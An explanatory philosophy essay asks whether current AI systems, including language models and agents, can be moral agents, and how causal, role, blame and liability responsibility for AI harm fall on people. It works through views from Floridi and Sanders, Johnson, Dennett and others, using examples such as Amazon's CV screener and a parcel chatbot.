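# Whether current AI systems are moral agents, and whether people can bear responsibility for the harm AI does

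## Moral agents, moral patients and the kinds of responsibility

A moral agent is a being that can act on moral judgement and that others can properly hold responsible for what it does. Western philosophers long reserved the term for human beings. AI systems have reopened the question because they now write software, help decide who gets a loan and drive cars with little supervision, and some of what they do hurts people. Can the system itself be at fault for that harm? If not, must some person answer for it, or might nobody be responsible? Both questions are harder than they need to be because people use the word "responsible" for at least five different things.

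### Agents and patients

In the minimal sense, an agent is anything that acts on its surroundings in response to them. A thermostat is an agent in this sense because it registers a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off. If it fails and the pipes freeze, the owner replaces it, but nobody considers it morally at fault.

A normal adult is a moral agent because she can see that an act would be wrong and hold back for that reason. If she goes ahead anyway, other people may fairly blame her. An infant can't do wrong, but it is a moral patient because others can wrong it, for example by neglecting it. Adults are moral patients too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, philosophers generally think that very young children and non-human animals lack the capacities that responsibility requires. It doesn't follow that anyone may hurt them. Likewise,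 proof that an AI system could suffer would show that it is a moral patient, but not that it is a moral agent.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose vocabulary much of this literature borrows, based responsibility on two capacities. A person must be able to understand the considerations that bear on her action and to direct her own behaviour. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces this idea back at least to Aristotle. A person with both capacities is open to praise and blame in general, but whether she is responsible for a particular event depends on further conditions.

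### The conditions and their excuses

*Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), in the same encyclopedia, sets out three conditions for responsibility that most accounts share, and each has a corresponding excuse. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff, 2009) gives the example of a visitor who knocks over a valuable vase while walking down a hall.

- She must have had some causal control over what happened. If a child charged down the hall and sent her stumbling into the vase, she can plead that she could not have prevented it.
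- She must have known what her action might lead to, or have been in a position to know. If someone had just put the vase behind the door she opened, she can plead that she had no way of knowing. Mere carelessness gives her no such plea.
- She must have acted freely. If a gunman ordered her to smash the vase, she can plead that she had no choice.

Many philosophers list only two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The difference matters little, because the shorter list treats freedom as part of control.

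Freedom is the contested condition. If every event follows inevitably from earlier events and the laws of nature, then perhaps no one could ever have acted otherwise, and some philosophers conclude that no one has the freedom that responsibility requires. Compatibilists deny that this follows. In a case Harry Frankfurt described in 1969, a man called Black is ready to make Jones perform a certain act if Jones shows any sign of not performing it. Jones performs it on his own, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics dispute whether Jones really had no alternative. Still, the case makes it harder to excuse a machine simply because earlier causes fixed its behaviour. Anyone who does so has to explain why the same reasoning would not excuse every human being.

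### One accident, five kinds of responsibility

Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain, which Deborah G. Johnson reprints in *Responsibility*, to show that the word "responsible" has several meanings. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, his drinking was responsible for the loss of the ship, he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible, and a court found him criminally responsible for negligence.

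Another of Duff's examples, a smaller accident, distinguishes these uses more clearly. The owner of a parked car comes home to find it badly damaged, and the driver who hit it tells her so. If we add that the driver was in a company's delivery van, the example involves all five kinds of responsibility.

The driver is causally responsible because her driving was a cause of the damage. A loose steering joint and a wet road may also have been causes. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) use a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. Many things pass this test. An accident investigation starts by identifying causes, but doing so settles very little about fault.

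She is also answerable, which means that the owner can fairly demand an explanation and could criticise her for walking off without giving one. Asking for an explanation is not the same as blaming her. Duff distinguishes two kinds of good answer. She may have a justification, such as that she steered into the car because a small boy had run into the road. Or she may have an excuse, such as that the steering failed although she and the company had looked after the van. In both cases she admits that she did the damage. If an unforeseeable fit had knocked her unconscious, she would be denying even that, since she was not acting at all.

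The driver is blameworthy when her explanation doesn't excuse her. If she swerved to spare a snail, the owner may believe her and still blame her. If the steering failed because she had skipped the regular checks, she could do nothing at the moment of the crash, but she is still to blame for skipping them.

Role responsibility exists before anything goes wrong. If the company employs a mechanic to inspect its vans, safe steering is his responsibility even when nothing breaks. Porter and colleagues divide role responsibility into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and on their account an AI system can have only tasks. A program that flags vans due for a service has that task but no moral or legal duty to anyone. They also ask whether the holder of a role can perform it. A mechanic assigned sixty vans to inspect in a morning has a responsibility he cannot meet.

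Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Under what lawyers call strict liability, to use Johnson's example, a company has to pay for harm from a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, allows vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution, whereas Porter and colleagues hold that liability requires causation. The two positions are compatible if someone, such as a driver, must have caused the damage but the party who pays need not have. Criminal liability without fault is more contentious, because a conviction condemns the person. Duff thinks it unjust to convict someone of letting polluting matter into a river when she could not reasonably have known she was doing it.

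In the accident with the boy in the road, the driver caused the damage and has to explain it. The mechanic did his job. Nobody is to blame, but under a rule of strict liability the company still has to pay.

### What a current AI system is

Most of the AI systems at issue today are built around a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of $p$, the penalty is $-\log p$, which is close to zero when $p$ is close to 1 and very large when $p$ is close to 0. Without a programmer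 entering any facts about vehicles, a model with enough training gives "brakes" a high probability after the words "the driver slammed on the".

A model in that state does little except continue text. Developers then train it using feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and reinforcement learning, a method that makes high-scoring outputs more probable, moves the model towards the answers they prefer. Developers use the same method on tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to poison a neighbour, the refusal usually comes from this stage of training. It is a trained tendency and does not require a line of code that forbids the answer, although companies often add separate filters.

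To produce output, software draws one token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Developers can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before each draw. Because of this process, called sampling, the same question can get different answers.

An AI agent is such a model with tools attached. A surrounding program treats some of the model's output as commands. It runs the search, executes the code or sends the email, then adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. By 2026 companies let this loop run for hours on a single assignment, often with no one approving each step. Porter and colleagues point to two features that set such systems apart from ordinary tools. Developers leave them under-specified, so they reach goals without explicit instructions and their outputs are harder to predict. People also delegate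 decisions to them. Engineers call this autonomy. It is functional autonomy, which means carrying out a task without step-by-step direction, as distinct from moral autonomy, which means governing one's conduct by one's own values.

Even the most independent AI agent works inside a sociotechnical system, meaning the people, organisations, rules and machines that together produce an outcome. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, shows how many parts of such a system can contribute to harm. Over two years in the 1980s, it massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing lists causes including software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator testified that she had got used to cryptic error messages,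 most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Without the other failures, any one person's negligence might not have killed anyone.

### Moor's grades of ethical agent

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), James Moor, who was a philosopher at Dartmouth College, sorts machines into four grades. They range from machines that merely have ethical effects to machines that are something like a person.

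- An ethical-impact agent has good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount is one.
- An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to varied situations and can work out a reasonable resolution when the principles conflict. Moor had to take his example from fiction: Isaac Asimov's robots, with their three laws.
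- A full ethical agent makes such judgements and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the model.

A machine can belong to several of Moor's grades at once. Only a full ethical agent is a "moral agent" in the sense of a being that others can properly blame. Moor proposes repairing or reprogramming an explicit ethical robot that misbehaves, roughly as one would a faulty thermostat.

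Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, classes most current systems, from autonomous vehicles to content filters, as implicit ethical agents, arguing that engineers hard-code their moral behaviour as safety constraints. That description fits systems like cash machines better than language models, whose refusals are mostly trained tendencies and which can write a reasoned answer to a new dilemma. Moor allowed that training a neural network might be one way to produce an explicit ethical agent, and he proposed judging a machine's competence chiefly by the justifications it can give. By that test, some language models have a claim to be explicit ethical agents. The test's weakness is that a machine might give an excellent justification that played no part in determining what it did.

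### Whether the machine is an agent, and whether a human is responsible

The fact that a machine is not a moral agent doesn't make the people behind it responsible for the harm it does. Storms are not moral agents either, and often nobody is responsible for the damage they cause. Porter and colleagues accept the consensus that AI systems lack the agency that moral responsibility requires, and add that this does not make it any simpler to attribute responsibility to designers, makers and users, who may themselves lack the usual control and knowledge. If a machine were a moral agent, its makers could still share the blame, much as a manager shares it with an employee she sent out unprepared.

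So all four pairs of answers are consistent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing discusses, for each pair, a writer who holds it or something close to it. Most philosophers deny that current computers are moral agents in the sense that involves responsibility, so the main dispute is between the first two pairs. A person can also accept one of these two pairs for one harm and the other for a different harm, since control and knowledge vary from case to case.

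- The machine is not a moral agent, and a human is responsible. Johnson argues that computers do nothing without the people who design, install and instruct them, and that calling the machine an agent draws attention away from those people.
- The machine is not a moral agent, and no human is responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that as people lose control over what their machines do, others can less and less reasonably hold them responsible, which leaves a "responsibility gap".
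- The machine is a moral agent, and a human is responsible as well. John Sullins imagines a robot nurse that works unsupervised and understands its duties, which he would count as a full moral agent; nothing in that description releases the hospital that put it on the ward.
- The machine is a moral agent, and no human is responsible. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders come nearest, since they would deal with a harmful artificial agent directly, by modifying or deleting it, where no human can be found accountable, though they call the machine "accountable" and stop short of "responsible".

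## Definitions on which an AI system counts as a moral agent

The usual definition requires a moral agent to be open to blame, and few philosophers think that any current computer is. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, dropped that requirement. They argued that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, a view they called "mind-less morality". Some other writers keep the requirement but argue that a machine could one day meet it, and others hold that moral agency belongs to people and machines together.

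### Agency at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders think that nobody can say whether something is an agent without first choosing which of its features to observe. They call such a set of features a level of abstraction. People choose different levels for different purposes. When discussing a car, a collector might note that it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner, a mechanic that the engine isn't the original, and an economist that the spare parts are expensive. Some levels explain more than others or fit the evidence better, so Floridi and Sanders don't treat all levels as equally good.

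They added three criteria so that an earthquake, which has large effects on its surroundings, would not count as an agent. Here $s$ is the state a system is in, $x$ is an input from outside, and $f$ is the rule that gives the next state, $f(s, x)$. An observer applies each criterion using only what she can see at her chosen level.

- A system is interactive if it and its surroundings act on each other. Inputs change $s$, and the system's outputs change something outside it.
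- A system is autonomous if $s$ can change without an input. This is much less than moral autonomy, since the system needs no values of its own.
- A system is adaptive if its experience can change the rule $f$ itself, so that it appears to learn.

They illustrate the method with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It had about 300 matchboxes, one for each position the machine might face, and each box held coloured beads that stood for the legal moves. The operator chose each move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. When Menace lost, he removed a bead for each move it had made. When it won or drew, he added beads for those moves, and after enough games it never lost.

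Someone who watches one game sees Menace respond to its opponent and choose its moves, but can't see it learn. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees it improve, so at that level it meets all three criteria and is an agent. A person who also looks inside the boxes sees that the operator adds and removes beads by a fixed rule. For her, the beads are part of the state $s$ and the rule $f$ never changes, so Menace is not an agent.

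The same goes for a chatbot. A user who sees only its answers can watch it change its approach after she corrects it. An engineer who can see the stored conversation and the model's fixed numbers sees one unchanging function applied to a longer text. Floridi and Sanders think a level that hides the code suits commercial software, because users can't read the code. Oddly, a program could then stop being an agent for its users when the company published its code, even though its behavior hadn't changed.

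### From agent to moral agent

Floridi and Sanders call an action morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil, and they count any agent capable of such actions as a moral agent. They imagine two carers in a hospital, H and W, who record a patient's condition, decide what to do and revise their methods based on past results. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is a program, but an observer at the chosen level of abstraction can't tell which is which. They argue that if the observer would call the human a moral agent, she should call the program one too.

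Floridi and Sanders respond to the objection that a program has no goals, intentions or freedom. They argue that programs already pursue goals, that an observer has no sure access to anyone's intentions, and that a program could have acted differently if it had chosen differently. They give more weight to the objection that nobody can sensibly blame a program. They agree that scolding one would be ridiculous, but they distinguish finding the source of a harm from deciding whether that source deserves blame. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing child is the source of something good, even though the dog is only playing a game. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother after trying to avoid both, so in their terms he was accountable for the evil he caused but not responsible for it.

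An agent is "accountable" in the narrow sense used here if it is the source of something good or bad. To be responsible, it must also have had the right intentions. An accountable agent need not be answerable, because the definition doesn't require it to explain itself.

If a program is accountable for harm, people can sanction it by modifying it, deleting it or disconnecting it from the network. Floridi and Sanders point out that antivirus software already treats infected files in much the same way. To judge whether a program is morally good or bad, people set a threshold. For an email filter, this might be a limit on the share of messages it sorts wrongly, and the filter is morally good as long as it stays under that limit. People have to choose the limit by their own ethical judgement, and the program has no part in the choice.

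### A program that screens CVs

*Moral agency without responsibility?* (Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) applies this definition to a program that Amazon developed to rate job applicants. The program marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges.

Suppose an observer sees the CVs that go into a hiring program and the ratings that come out, but not the algorithm. The program is interactive because it responds to the CVs, autonomous because it sorts the applicants without anyone directing it, and adaptive because it learns from data. Because it also discriminates against women, it is a moral agent on Floridi and Sanders's definition, and they would call it accountable for the discrimination but not responsible for it.

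A company that adopted this view might set a limit on the gap between the average ratings of equally qualified men and women, and modify the program whenever the gap exceeded it. Amazon did something similar without adopting the view or needing to decide whether its program was a moral agent. It tried to prevent the discrimination, did not fully succeed, and shut the program down.

### Conditions that would make a machine responsible

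Daniel Dennett set a much higher standard, and a machine that met it would be open to blame. He called something an intentional system if people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational thing with beliefs and desires. A chess program qualifies, because its opponent can often predict a move by supposing that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing, Dennett thought in 1997 that many computers were already intentional systems. He suggested that a machine would have to be a higher-order system to be morally responsible, which meant that it also had beliefs about its beliefs and could reason about its desires. He thought that HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would qualify.

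Language models make Dennett's test harder to apply than it was in 1997. A model can write that it was wrong to assume something and then revise its answer, and a user may predict its behavior quite well by supposing that it has beliefs about its own beliefs. If successful prediction is all that having a belief requires, the model may have such beliefs. But it learned from a lot of text in which people discuss what they believe, so it might write such sentences even if it had no beliefs.

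In 2006 John Sullins, who imagined the robot nurse, proposed three conditions for a robot to be a moral agent. No other agent may directly control the robot while it does its task. Its behaviour must look intentional at a suitable level of abstraction. It must also be in a position of responsibility, meaning that it fills a social role and appears to understand that role's duties. He thought that even the modest robots of the time were moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of abstraction, but that a robot fit to be a nurse was some way off. Most of the difficulty lies in understanding the duties. A robot can clean a hospital ward unsupervised without knowing, as a nurse does, that the patients depend on it.

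Christian List compares AI systems with corporations. A company isn't a human being, yet people hold companies responsible for what they do. List and Philip Pettit developed a theory of such group agents in *Group Agency* (2011), and Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applies their conditions to AI. On their account an agent has states that represent how things are and states that specify how things should be, and it can act when the two don't match. A simple robot can do this much. Before others can hold an agent responsible, it must also meet three further conditions:

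- it faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong;
- it has the understanding, and access to the evidence, that it needs to judge the options morally;
- it has the control it needs to choose between them.

These conditions don't mention a human body, so if a company can meet them, a machine presumably could too, in principle. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because when a company considers whether to recall a dangerous product, its directors and staff do the considering, and they are already moral agents. An AI system has no such members, so it would need to have the understanding itself.

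Dai allows that someone could argue that a language model meets all three conditions: it produces one text rather than another, it can evaluate which is morally better, and that evaluation might determine which one it produces. But Dai argues that for many kinds of harm the model lacks the relevant control, since a system may represent a moral judgement and still be unable to act on it. Most of the research Dai discusses tested models on written dilemmas, but an AI agent that can send emails and run code has more ways to act on any moral judgement it makes.

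Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, defends a middle position in which agency comes in degrees. She counts a chess program as an agent because it pursues a goal intelligently and its programmers, who would lose to it themselves, can't dictate its move in a given position. To be a moral agent in what she calls a functional sense, a machine must also recognise the morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. Her example is a chatbot that detects that a user is in a mental crisis and offers help. The CV program would fail this test because it did harm without processing any moral information.

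Misselhorn doesn't think the chatbot is responsible for what it does, since it lacks consciousness, free will and intentionality. Even its functional agency depends on people. If humanity died out and the chatbot went on running, no one would be left to interpret what appeared on its screen, and it would no longer be a moral agent. A last surviving human would still be a moral agent, even with no one else left.

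### Functional criteria for language models

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, uses a method that is sometimes close to Misselhorn's, but he assumes that language models are not moral agents. He asks when people can trust them to simulate moral agency, for example when controlling a driverless public bus. Older criteria often required that engineers be able to trace a system's reasoning through explicit rules. Nobody can trace a language model's reasoning that way, so Brophy proposes judging it mainly by its behaviour.

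Brophy lists ten criteria. The first, moral concordance, means that the system's behaviour consistently fits widely accepted moral principles. The system should also be sensitive to context, keep to a coherent set of values, respect the fact that people disagree about morality, and withstand attempts to manipulate it. People should be able to correct it and to see, at least partly, how it reached a decision. The remaining criteria are trustworthiness, functional autonomy and moral imagination. Brophy tested OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o on hypothetical bus scenarios and found its answers impressive, but he admits that many of the criteria are hard to measure in open-ended settings.

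Brophy calls a system that meets such standards morally competent. Writers who reserve "moral competence" for doing the right thing because of the morally relevant considerations would call meeting these standards moral performance. His standard may well be sensible for deciding whether to put the bus on the road. But if the bus then hits a pedestrian, he expects the blame to lie with some combination of designers, companies and regulators.

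### Agency shared between people and things

Some writers object to looking for the moral agent in a single person or machine. In the 1980s, Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law founded actor-network theory, a sociological approach that treats both people and things as "actants", or participants that can act. Latour used the example of a door that people keep forgetting to shut. If someone fits a mechanical closer, the door shuts, but everyone then has to walk through at the closer's pace, so a device that people shaped also shapes what they do. When someone asked Latour whether a person or a weapon was responsible for a killing, he replied that "It is neither people nor guns that kill", and that the various actants must share the responsibility.

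Peter-Paul Verbeek's mediation theory draws on Latour. As Fritz and colleagues explain it, a technology affects both how people see the world and what they do in it. A recruiter who sees a low rating beside an applicant's name may read the CV as weak. The rating also makes it easier for her to reject the applicant, though she could still offer an interview. Verbeek infers that the moral agent is a composite of human and technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing distinguishes three contributions in his account, those of the person acting, the designer and the artefact. He does not think the artefact is a moral agent by itself, and he thinks designers bear great responsibility because they shape how other people act.

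Deborah Johnson accepts that technology shapes action, but she holds that computers are moral entities, not moral agents. They matter to the moral assessment of an action, and their design reflects the purposes of the people who made them, but they have no purposes that come from a freedom to act. In later work with Mario Verdicchio, she described a "triadic agency" made up of users, designers and the machine. In the hiring case, the personnel department wants to select candidates efficiently, the designers build a program to do this, and the program rates the CVs. On their account, only the people can be responsible. An investigator works back from the program to its designers or users, but she must also examine what the program did to determine how much responsibility each person bears.

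Johnson's claim that computers do nothing unless people build and start them remains true of today's AI agents. It is less clear that each of their actions carries out a purpose someone gave them. A user may set only a broad goal and let the system choose hundreds of steps, including some that neither the user nor the designers would have wanted.

### Whether to keep the term for human beings

Fritz and colleagues think the approaches of Floridi, Verbeek and Johnson all put human responsibility at risk, and they want to reserve the term "moral agency" for human beings. They count eight candidates for responsibility when an AI system harms someone, and don't see how calling the system a moral agent helps anyone choose among them.

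Critics argue that Floridi's use of "moral agent" is redundant. They point out that avalanches, chainsaws and rabid dogs can all cause suffering, but nobody calls them moral, and that people can repair a faulty program or switch it off without calling it moral. The comparison with avalanches is unfair, because Floridi and Sanders introduced their three criteria to exclude things like earthquakes. The comparison with dogs is fairer, since Floridi and Sanders accept that a dog can be a moral agent. The charge of redundancy is stronger, because once "moral agent" no longer implies blame, it adds little to "source of harm".

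Floridi and Sanders see a practical benefit in calling programs accountable, because they think people will then be less tempted to hold some human responsible no matter what. Fritz and colleagues fear that the people who really are responsible will escape blame too easily. Both are predictions about how people will behave once they start calling programs accountable, and a philosophical argument can't settle which is right.

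They object that Verbeek's account is circular. If people become moral agents only through interacting with technology, it is hard to say who freely began the interaction, or which individual should answer for the result. They still praise his description of how technology influences people, and think he could keep it while reserving moral agency for humans. They prefer Johnson's view, which they find consistent and almost accurate, but they object to her using "agency" for people, for machines and for the two together. They would rather she called the machine a "factor" or a "cause". Brey (2014) similarly calls such components "moral factors". These terms allow an investigation to include the machine's role without suggesting that the machine might be to blame.

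### The reply that nobody can see intentions

A defender of a functional definition can reply that the critics rely on something nobody can check. Fritz and colleagues require intentions, and Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, requires sentience. Nobody can directly observe even another person's intentions. A manager who concludes that a recruiter rejected women on purpose infers this from what the recruiter said and did. The defender can argue that if behaviour is good enough evidence for a human being, it should be good enough for a machine.

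One answer is that the same behaviour can be better evidence of intentions in a person than in a machine. The manager knows that she has intentions and that the recruiter is the same kind of creature. A language model has learned to imitate the writing of people who had intentions, which could also explain why it sounds as if it has them. An engineer can also examine a program's workings, much as an observer can open Menace's matchboxes. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's own levels of abstraction to distinguish human moral agents from computers. Matching behaviour is therefore not enough to show that a machine has intentions, though none of this proves that it can't have them.

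The reply also gives less support for blaming the machine than it may seem to, because Floridi and Sanders ignore intentions when deciding whether something is a moral agent but consider them when deciding whether it is responsible. If nobody can tell whether a program has intentions, whether it deserves blame is at best an open question.

### What the definition changes

Suppose the CV program marks a woman down because she captained a women's chess club. Floridi and Sanders would say that the program is a moral agent, Johnson would say that only the people involved are, and Verbeek would attribute moral agency to the people and the program together. They disagree largely about how to use the term, since they could agree on everything the program did.

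Floridi and Sanders agree with Johnson that she should not blame the program. Calling it a moral agent doesn't enable it to see why the rating was unfair, and doesn't excuse Amazon from giving her any explanation it owes her.

For Dennett, Sullins and List, whether she can blame the machine depends on whether it meets their conditions. A program that only rates CVs has no beliefs about its beliefs, doesn't understand its duties and can't act on a moral judgement. A language model doing the same job could write her a persuasive account of why the rating was unfair, but it is much harder to say whether it would understand what it had written.

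## Whether an AI system's choices are its own

A machine that fully understood why a rating was unfair might still not be blameworthy, because humans had chosen its goals. People normally blame someone for a choice only if it was her own, not if a hypnotist made it for her. Whether a machine's choices can be its own depends on whether it is autonomous, a word with two easily confused senses.

### Functional and moral autonomy

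Functional autonomy, or working without step-by-step direction, comes in degrees. A robot vacuum cleaner has much less of it than an AI agent that repairs a company's software overnight. Chai and Railton (2026) similarly describe agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. Neither definition covers where the system's aims came from.

Moral autonomy is self-government. For Immanuel Kant, a rational being is autonomous because it can give itself the moral law, which means accepting a principle as binding and acting on it even when something else would suit it better. Harry Frankfurt's account is less demanding and concerns a person's attitude to her own desires. Of two addicts who take a drug, one hates his craving and the other is happy to have it. Only the second acts on a desire he endorses. A torturer who is content with his desires could pass Frankfurt's test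 but not Kant's. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) quotes Gerald Dworkin, who defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and either identify with them or change them.

Confusing the engineer's sense of "autonomous" with the philosopher's leads to bad arguments in both directions. One is that AI agents are autonomous, autonomous beings answer for what they do, and so the agent is responsible and the company isn't. The first premise is true only in the engineer's sense and the second only in the philosopher's. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) call this a category mistake and warn that once a company attributes a failure to "autonomous behavior", people stop asking who set the system's permissions and who approved its use.

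The opposite mistake is to conclude that because a system has no moral autonomy, people must have chosen everything it does. Medsker and Virmani come close to this when they write that whatever looks like a system's decision always results from applying objectives and constraints that people originally chose. Their claim has the same problem as Johnson's view, since people can choose the objectives without deciding on every step.

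### The manipulation argument

Philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible usually name a capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness or emotion, and engineers reply that they will build it in. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this exchange by supposing that robots already have every capacity that moral agency requires. They argue that robots would still not be responsible, because products of engineering can't have the relevant kind of autonomy.

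The argument about robots relies on a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented, but after years of reflection she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he has brainwashers erase Beth's values and install Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she thinks about it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their minds are now the same in every relevant respect. If he is right, autonomy depends on a person's history as well as her present state of mind.

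1. An agent is morally responsible for an action only if it is autonomous.
2. An agent isn't autonomous when it acts on values that it can't shed, unless it arranged this itself.
3. A robot can't shed its basic goals, and its makers put them there.
4. So a robot isn't morally responsible for what it does in pursuit of those goals.

Hakli and Mäkelä don't think machine learning makes a robot's choices its own. Before a robot can learn anything, it needs an objective, such as a reward function (the rule that scores its actions in reinforcement learning). Its makers supply that objective, which guides whatever the robot learns later.

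Compatibilists can reply that human beings don't choose their genes or their parents either. *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply* (Moore 2024) describes compatibilism as the view that people are free if they want to do what they do, identify with it, and would respond to reasons against it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza made the last of these conditions central in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Suppose a clerk takes a bribe, but would have refused it if she had learned that the money came from a children's hospital. Her way of deciding is reasons-responsive, so she can be to blame however she came to be that sort of person. A compulsive thief who would steal even with a policeman standing next to him isn't responsive to reasons in this way.

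Hakli and Mäkelä expect this reply. They say that a particular kind of outside influence undermines autonomy, and that ordinary upbringing isn't of that kind. They imagine a boy who takes on the values of his tyrannical father, a soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to question what he is doing and eventually becomes a peace activist. He could shed the values he was raised with, but they doubt that a robot could do the same.

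The comparison with manipulation holds in some ways. Developers deliberately give a model its dispositions, for their own purposes and without its consent. They do this by adjusting numbers inside the model, much as the dean bypassed Beth's reasoning when persuasion failed. A language model in ordinary use also can't retrain itself.

But the brainwashers destroyed values that Beth had spent years refining, whereas an untrained model is a set of more or less random numbers with no values to destroy. An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts this against machines, arguing that a dog has some dispositions before anyone trains it, while a machine's behaviour comes directly from human intervention. Still, the lack of an earlier nature makes training look less like brainwashing and more like creating someone.

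Mele replies that if a devil created an agent with values it could never shed, those values would be compelled even though the devil overrode nothing. Hakli and Mäkelä add that the source of the compulsion need not be an agent. This makes premise 2 too strong. Babies are born averse to pain and quick to attach themselves to whoever cares for them. They didn't choose these traits, and as adults they mostly can't shed them. If evolution can compel values as a devil can, nobody is responsible for anything they do out of fear or love. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that an adult's other values keep the innate ones in check. But that reply is about the adult's capacities, and they have already granted that the robot has every capacity it needs.

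Premise 3 also fits language models badly. In the first stage of training, a model picks up dispositions from text by millions of people who were not trying to shape it, which is at least a little like an upbringing. The later stages, in which developers reward the behaviour they want, are closer to what Hakli and Mäkelä describe. Even then, the reward is not necessarily the model's goal, since the finished model runs without being scored. Training leaves it with many tendencies, including some its developers didn't intend and some a user can talk it out of. The mercenary rejected a value after reflection, which is very different from giving way to a clever user. But the fact that engineers made a model doesn't settle whether it could reject a value in that way, which depends on what it can do now.

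### Sampling and choice

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, objects to what language models are, whatever their history. His argument has five steps.

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. To do so, the agent must have states that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
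4. Language models built on the transformer, the design that most of them use, don't meet these requirements.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet illustrates the second step with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it has not made a mistake in the way a person does when they think there is a dog in the yard and there isn't. He thinks a language model's sentences are like the thermometer's reading.

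A model can answer the same question differently each time, which may look like choice. Keshet replies that this variety comes from random draws, and that randomness doesn't make an action anyone's own.

An example with invented probabilities shows how much this reply establishes. A customer asks a shop's chatbot whether her parcel has left the warehouse. The shop's records, which are in the model's input, show that it hasn't. The second column below gives the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer. The third column gives those probabilities after a developer has sharpened them by squaring each probability $p_i$ and dividing by the sum of the squares, $p_i^2 / \sum_j p_j^2$.

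| First word | Original | Sharpened | Model A, after the customer mentions the hospital | Model B, after the same message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.90 | 0.992 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Yes | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Sorry | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With the original probabilities, about 80 of every 1,000 customers in this position get a false "Yes". Nothing about those 80 explains why they got it and the others didn't. Sharpening the probabilities cuts the number to about 8, and if the software always took the most probable word, no one would get a false "Yes". The chatbot would then be more accurate and completely predictable, but its answers would be no more its own than before.

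If the customer adds that she will cancel a hospital appointment to wait in for the parcel, the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.08 to 0.01 in Model A and doesn't change in Model B. Only Model A's answer depends on the cancelled appointment, which makes a false "Yes" worse. Both models use the same kind of random draw, so this dependence comes from the computation that produces the probabilities. If the system chooses anything, it must do so in that computation.

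Keshet is right that sampling isn't choosing, but it doesn't follow that a system that samples makes no choices. He would also conclude that a model that always picked the most probable word makes no choices, since he agrees with compatibilists that freedom doesn't require indeterminism. His argument therefore depends on his fourth step.

Keshet supports that step partly by describing how developers train such models. He writes that the models learn to predict the next word of human text, and that sampling plays no part until training is over. This is true of the first stage of training but leaves out reinforcement learning, which scores answers the model has sampled. Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, because that training is sensitive to what their outputs help to bring about. He thinks systems trained only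 by supervised learning, which teaches them to match given examples, are not agents. According to course slides from Sorbonne Université, Butlin has also raised a worry much like Keshet's, that sampling from a statistical model of human language looks nothing like pursuing a goal.

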